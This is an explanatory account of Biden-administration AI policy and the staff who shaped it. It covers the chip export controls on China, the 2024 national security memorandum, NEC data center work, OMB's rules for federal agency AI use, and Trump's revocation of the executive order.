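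The same caution applies to the 270-day tasks, which the White House said agencies had completed on schedule in July 2024. Buchanan had told the Washington AI Network in June that a national security memorandum on AI was due on July 26 and that "we can't miss." Biden signed it on October 24. The White House may still have met the deadline, because the order only required Reed and the national security adviser to submit a proposed memorandum to Biden by July 26.

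### Revocation in January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other directives. The Republican platform had promised to repeal the AI order. The AI Council had no basis in statute, so the revocation ended it. In a second order on January 23, Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his own policy.

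Buchanan had predicted at CSIS that there would be "far more continuity than not," with disagreement mostly over how domestic agencies used AI. He was partly right, though the arrangement that had put the deputy chief of staff in charge ended. The companies' voluntary commitments did not depend on the order, and Trump left Biden's data center order in force until July 2025. The AI Safety Institute also survived, although the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

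### Kamala Harris and her AI staff

On May 4, 2023, Harris led the meeting that started work on the commitments. The executives present were Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Zients, Reed, Raimondo and Prabhakar also attended, according to the White House (2023). Biden dropped in and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger." Harris said afterward that companies had a moral as well as a legal duty to make their products safe. Biden later shared the credit, saying "Kamala and I convened the CEOs" in his *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

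On July 12, nine days before the companies announced their commitments, she met the consumer, labor and civil rights leaders. She told them that protecting consumers and encouraging innovation were compatible. The companies had more access than these groups to the White House talks, so the meeting gave the groups a chance to press a senior official.

On November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, Harris made the same case in a speech at the American embassy in London. She was about to attend the British government's AI safety summit, which focused on the most advanced systems and the catastrophes they might cause. Harris accepted that danger but said other harms could also feel "existential" to the people they affect. Her examples included an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs.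 She also announced the AI Safety Institute and OMB's draft rules for agencies, and said about 30 countries had joined an American declaration on the military use of AI.

Two members of Vice President Harris's staff worked on AI. Ami Fields-Meyer was a policy adviser who worked on it until he left in the spring of 2024, and Ike Irby advised her on domestic policy, including AI. Her chief of staff had a seat on the AI Council, which gave her office a formal part in carrying out the executive order on AI.

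The strongest case for Harris as a policymaker concerns deepfake sexual abuse. *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) says that AI developers and data providers made voluntary commitments to curb it "following the Vice President's leadership." The White House published the document on October 30, 2024, six days before an election in which she was the Democratic candidate, so it had a motive to give her generous credit. But the claim is plausible, because she had raised the subject in London a year earlier.

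Other people had written most of what Harris announced. The institute came out of Biden's order and was part of the Commerce Department, and OMB wrote the rules for agencies. Buchanan credited both Biden and Harris with bringing in the chief executives, but said that White House staff then worked out the commitments with the companies. Harris had more influence over which harms the administration talked about and which groups it listened to than over the text of its policies.

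## The National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the budget office

On October 7, 2022, three days after OSTP published its non-binding Blueprint, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions, which NSC staff had been working on since 2021, were the administration's first major AI measure with legal force. The NEC and OMB did most of their AI work later, under the executive order of October 2023 and a national security memorandum of October 2024.

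### The NSC's technology staff

| Post | Holder | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology | Anne Neuberger | January 20, 2021 | January 17, 2025 |
| Coordinator for technology and national security | Jason Matheny | March 2021 | June 2022 |
| | Tarun Chhabra | Between May 15 and September 12, 2024 | January 2025 |
| Senior director for technology and national security | Tarun Chhabra | January 2021 | Between May 15 and September 12, 2024 |
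| Director for technology and national security | Ben Buchanan | 2021 | June 2023 |

Matheny had run the intelligence agencies' research-funding arm and founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). While serving as the NSC's coordinator, he was also OSTP's deputy director for national security and a deputy assistant to the president, the trade outlet MeriTalk reported. CSET announced the appointment on March 8, 2021, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments*. Matheny later became head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization.

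The transition team named Chhabra senior director on January 8, 2021. He was still a special assistant to the president and senior director in May 2024, when he and a State Department official led the American delegation to talks with China on AI risk (Watson, 2024, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*). By September 12 he was a deputy assistant and coordinator, according to a White House (2024) list of meeting participants. His biographies, such as the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, give only the later title, so a reader could assume he was coordinator for all four years.

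Neuberger came from the National Security Agency, where she had headed cybersecurity. Her White House post was new, and MeriTalk described it mainly as a job coordinating the government's cybersecurity work. She was a deputy assistant to the president, one rank above Chhabra until his promotion. Her exact dates come from a copy of Wikipedia's article *Anne Neuberger*.

### The chip export controls

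Export controls require companies to get a government license before selling certain products abroad. The October 2022 controls limited China's ability to buy or make high-end chips, according to *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export licensing at the Commerce Department. Nvidia and AMD, the leading American chip designers, could no longer freely sell their best AI chips to Chinese customers, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The controls also restricted American citizens and green card holders from supporting some chipmaking in China. Companies had to suspend certain activities there immediately unless they got an exemption, according to Ambrose's *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (2022).

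The idea came from a small group on the NSC staff. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan named himself, Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. They believed that computing power would decide who led in AI. Research published in 2020 had shown that AI models improved predictably as developers used more computing power to train them, and Buchanan had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that summer that American policy should focus on computing power instead of data. The United States was well placed to act on this because it and a few partners, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, dominated the supply chain for advanced chips.

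The NSC could not issue the controls itself, so it needed the Commerce Department. Alan Estevez, who headed Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, recalled that Chhabra and Matheny told him over breakfast, soon after he took the job, that they were planning something big and would need his help. He also recalled that the White House wanted to restrict more items than Commerce did. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* reports both recollections and puts the work that followed at about six months. Matheny left before the controls came out.

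Several people have received credit for the controls. Ambrose called Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, "an architect" of them, and the news site Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects." Former officials interviewed for *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* singled out Chhabra's bureaucratic skill and determination. These accounts are fairly consistent. The staff worked out the policy and pushed it through the departments, and Sullivan took it up when few people at his level were thinking about AI. Chhabra was the most senior of the staff after Matheny left. Buchanan said Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope" while the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine were getting most of the attention.

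It is less clear how much the government as a whole was thinking about the most advanced AI. It officially justified the policy on military grounds, including China's use of American chips in nuclear weapons work. At CSIS in December 2024, Buchanan said he had long been convinced that advanced AI mattered for national security, but he declined to say what his colleagues had in mind in 2022. He thought the military facts were enough to justify the policy anyway.

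Buchanan wanted stricter controls than Sullivan approved, and he has since said what he would change. In 2023 Commerce adopted a limit based on a chip's performance density, roughly its computing power for its size, and Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the first version of the controls should have included that limit. Commerce did not restrict high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, until December 2, 2024. On chipmaking equipment, the administration negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan instead of using American law to impose a near-total ban. Both countries eventually joined the controls, which Buchanan counted as a success. His interviewer pointed out that equipment exports to China had doubled after the controls began.

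### The dispute over outside ties

Buchanan joined the NSC staff on loan from Georgetown. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets the government borrow specialists from universities and research organizations, which usually keep paying them. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it monthly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on records the newspaper obtained through a freedom of information request. The records also show that Matheny, Buchanan's former boss at CSET, brought him in.

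The newspaper was concerned about CSET's main donor, Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was also a major investor in the AI company Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. In 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls. Chhabra had been a senior fellow at CSET too, and now heads national security policy at Anthropic.

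Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had raised a broader version of this complaint in July 2024, when he asked the Commerce and Transportation departments, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Trade Commission about staff on loan who were helping to carry out Biden's AI order. In his letters, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he cited concerns that such people were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people." He did not directly ask the White House about its own staff in those letters. In September he wrote to Matheny at RAND to ask what part it had played in drafting the order, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024).

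Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The reimbursements weaken the part of the complaint about Buchanan's pay, since taxpayers ultimately covered it. His *Foreign Affairs* article also came out before Anthropic existed, so the company's interests can't explain his view of computing power. But CSET already depended on Open Philanthropy's funding when he wrote it. The more plausible concern is that a donor can decide which experts have well-funded jobs and are therefore available when a new administration is hiring. The newspaper made a similar point, while noting that donors often support people who already agree with them.

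The article also says that Trump "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports," without saying which one. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding a January 2025 Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, but this did not remove the 2022 controls on China.

### The national security memorandum

Biden's 2023 executive order left most national security uses of AI to a separate document, which he signed on October 24, 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has three aims: to keep the United States ahead in developing safe AI, to get the military and intelligence agencies to use it, and to promote international rules. A classified annex covers subjects such as countering adversaries' use of AI.

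The memorandum rests on the argument that the government has less influence over advanced AI than it had over earlier technologies because private companies pay for it. The Defense Department had funded much of the early work on nuclear weapons, space and the internet, so officials understood those technologies and could influence how they developed. With AI, Buchanan said at CSIS, the government had "very little control" over what companies released. Defense officials could truthfully say they had used AI for decades, but much of that experience was with systems built for one task. The memorandum was meant to get them to adopt the newer general-purpose models as well.

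The main tasks for White House offices and for testing AI models were these:

| Office or agency | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| National security adviser | Bring agencies together to find ways of speeding up visas for people who work with sensitive technologies | January 22, 2025 |
| National Security Agency | Develop fast classified tests of whether AI models could help with cyberattacks | February 21, 2025 |
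| AI Safety Institute | Seek voluntary tests of at least two advanced models before their release | April 22, 2025 |
| NEC director | Coordinate an assessment of the American AI industry's strengths and risks | April 22, 2025 |
| Chair of the Council of Economic Advisers | Analyze the market for AI talent | April 22, 2025 |
| Chief of staff's office | Coordinate faster permits for data centers and their power supply | No date |

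Every dated task in the table was due after Biden left office, the earliest by two days, so whether agencies did the work depended largely on Trump. The memorandum did require agencies to set up two groups sooner, one on buying AI for defense and intelligence and the other to coordinate their chief AI officers.

The memorandum also required seven departments and agencies, including Defense and Commerce, to send the president yearly progress reports through the national security adviser for at least five years. This channel was separate from the AI Council, where agencies had reported to Bruce Reed on their work under the 2023 order.

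A speaker at the CSIS event said the memorandum and the earlier domestic documents read as if different administrations had written them. Buchanan replied that the same people had written them and that the policies were consistent, because safety standards had helped technologies such as railroads go faster. The memorandum did keep safety testing and civil rights protections, but the administration's emphasis had shifted a long way, from protecting people against unfair algorithms in 2022 to staying ahead of China in 2024.

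### The National Economic Council

Biden brought Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor and critic of the big technology companies, to the NEC in March 2021 as special assistant for technology and competition policy. Wu worked mainly on antitrust, including a July 2021 executive order that asked agencies across the government to promote competition. He left in January 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he had little time there to work on the AI boom.

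Elizabeth Kelly had more influence on AI policy itself. She handled financial regulation and technology at the NEC, and the Commerce Department credited her with much of the domestic side of the 2023 order, especially its provisions on competition, privacy, workers and consumers. On February 7, 2024, Commerce announced that she would lead the AI Safety Institute, where she was in charge of carrying out part of the order she had helped write. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. The memorandum later made the institute the government's main point of contact with developers for such tests, which remained voluntary.

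In 2024 the NEC turned to data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. On September 12 the White House met with AI companies and utilities, then announced a data center task force led jointly by the NEC, the NSC and the deputy chief of staff's office. The task force was to find out what developers needed, get each agency to name a single contact, and look for gaps in the government's legal powers. Brainard attended the meeting with three of her staff: Navtej Dhillon, a deputy director, and the advisers Neelesh Nerurkar and Jack Groarke.

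Brainard made the economic case the following month, in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (2024). She argued that the United States had lost important industries overseas before because the public sector had failed to support them, and that it should not let that happen with AI. She promised faster construction of clean energy and power lines for data centers, and low electricity bills for households.

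These goals were hard to combine, as the White House's *AI Assessment* (2025) shows. The NEC coordinated it as part of the study the memorandum required. It cites an Energy Department forecast that data centers would use about 7 to 12 percent of the country's electricity by 2028, up from 4.4 percent in 2023. Power projects that began operating in 2023 had typically waited five years to connect to the grid, and a new transmission line took about four years to build. AI companies wanted power much sooner. The assessment recommended faster connections and permits but kept Biden's goal of a carbon-free power sector by 2035. It also warned against letting a few companies dominate AI, since the cost of training a leading model was already keeping competitors out.

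The assessment came out on January 14, 2025, the day Biden signed his order on data centers. It says he signed the memorandum "last month," but he had signed it almost three months earlier, so staff probably wrote that passage in November. The assessment covers only power and permits, one part of the wider study due in April.

The NEC helped lead the task force and contributed most of the economics, but it did not control data center policy. The memorandum assigned the economic analysis to the NEC and permits to the chief of staff's office, where Buchanan worked on them.

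### The Office of Management and Budget

OMB wrote the rules for the government's own use of AI, and three of its officials mattered most. Shalanda Young, the director, signed the rules. Jason Miller, deputy director for management from April 2021, oversaw how agencies ran their operations. Clare Martorana, the federal chief information officer, was responsible for technology policy across agencies. She had held the equivalent job at the government's personnel office before Biden named her to the OMB post in March 2021, according to Nextgov.

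Executive Order 14110 gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 150 days to issue what became its main AI rule, telling agencies how to manage AI and what precautions to take when a system could affect people's rights or safety. The order drew some of those precautions from OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's framework for managing AI risks. They included checking for discrimination, telling people when an agency was using AI, and offering human consideration and a remedy when a decision went against someone.

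OMB published draft guidance on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and took public comments until December 5. It could move quickly because its staff had been working on the guidance before the order came out. Young issued the final version, memorandum M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, 150 days after the order.

Each agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer. The large departments also had to set up a board of senior officials to oversee AI. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to put the precautions in place for any system that could affect rights or safety. After that date, they had to stop using any such system that lacked them.

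For example, before the deadline, a department that used software to help decide who qualified for a benefit had to write down what the software was for and what could go wrong, test it in realistic conditions, and have someone who had not built it review the results. It also had to check whether the software treated some groups worse than others. Once the software was in use, the department had to keep monitoring it, tell people when it had contributed to a decision against them, and, where practicable, let them appeal to a person.

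Departments could lawfully miss the deadline, but they had to explain why to OMB, which also reviewed their budgets. OMB could grant an extension of up to a year. A chief AI officer could also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, and had to report the waiver to OMB.

The rule did not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems, such as those the military uses for command and intelligence. Officials wrote a separate framework for these, which accompanied the White House memorandum of October 2024. It followed OMB's model, with chief AI officers, oversight boards and extra precautions for "high-impact" uses, and also banned some uses. The NSC's Deputies Committee, a group of second-ranking officials from the departments, had to approve the framework. OMB issued a second memorandum that fall, M-24-18, on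 how agencies should buy AI.

The December deadline passed seven weeks before Biden left office. Trump's AI order of January 23, 2025, gave OMB 60 days to revise both memorandums, and OMB replaced them on April 3. The new rules kept the chief AI officers and still required precautions for "high-impact" AI, but gave agencies another year to adopt them.
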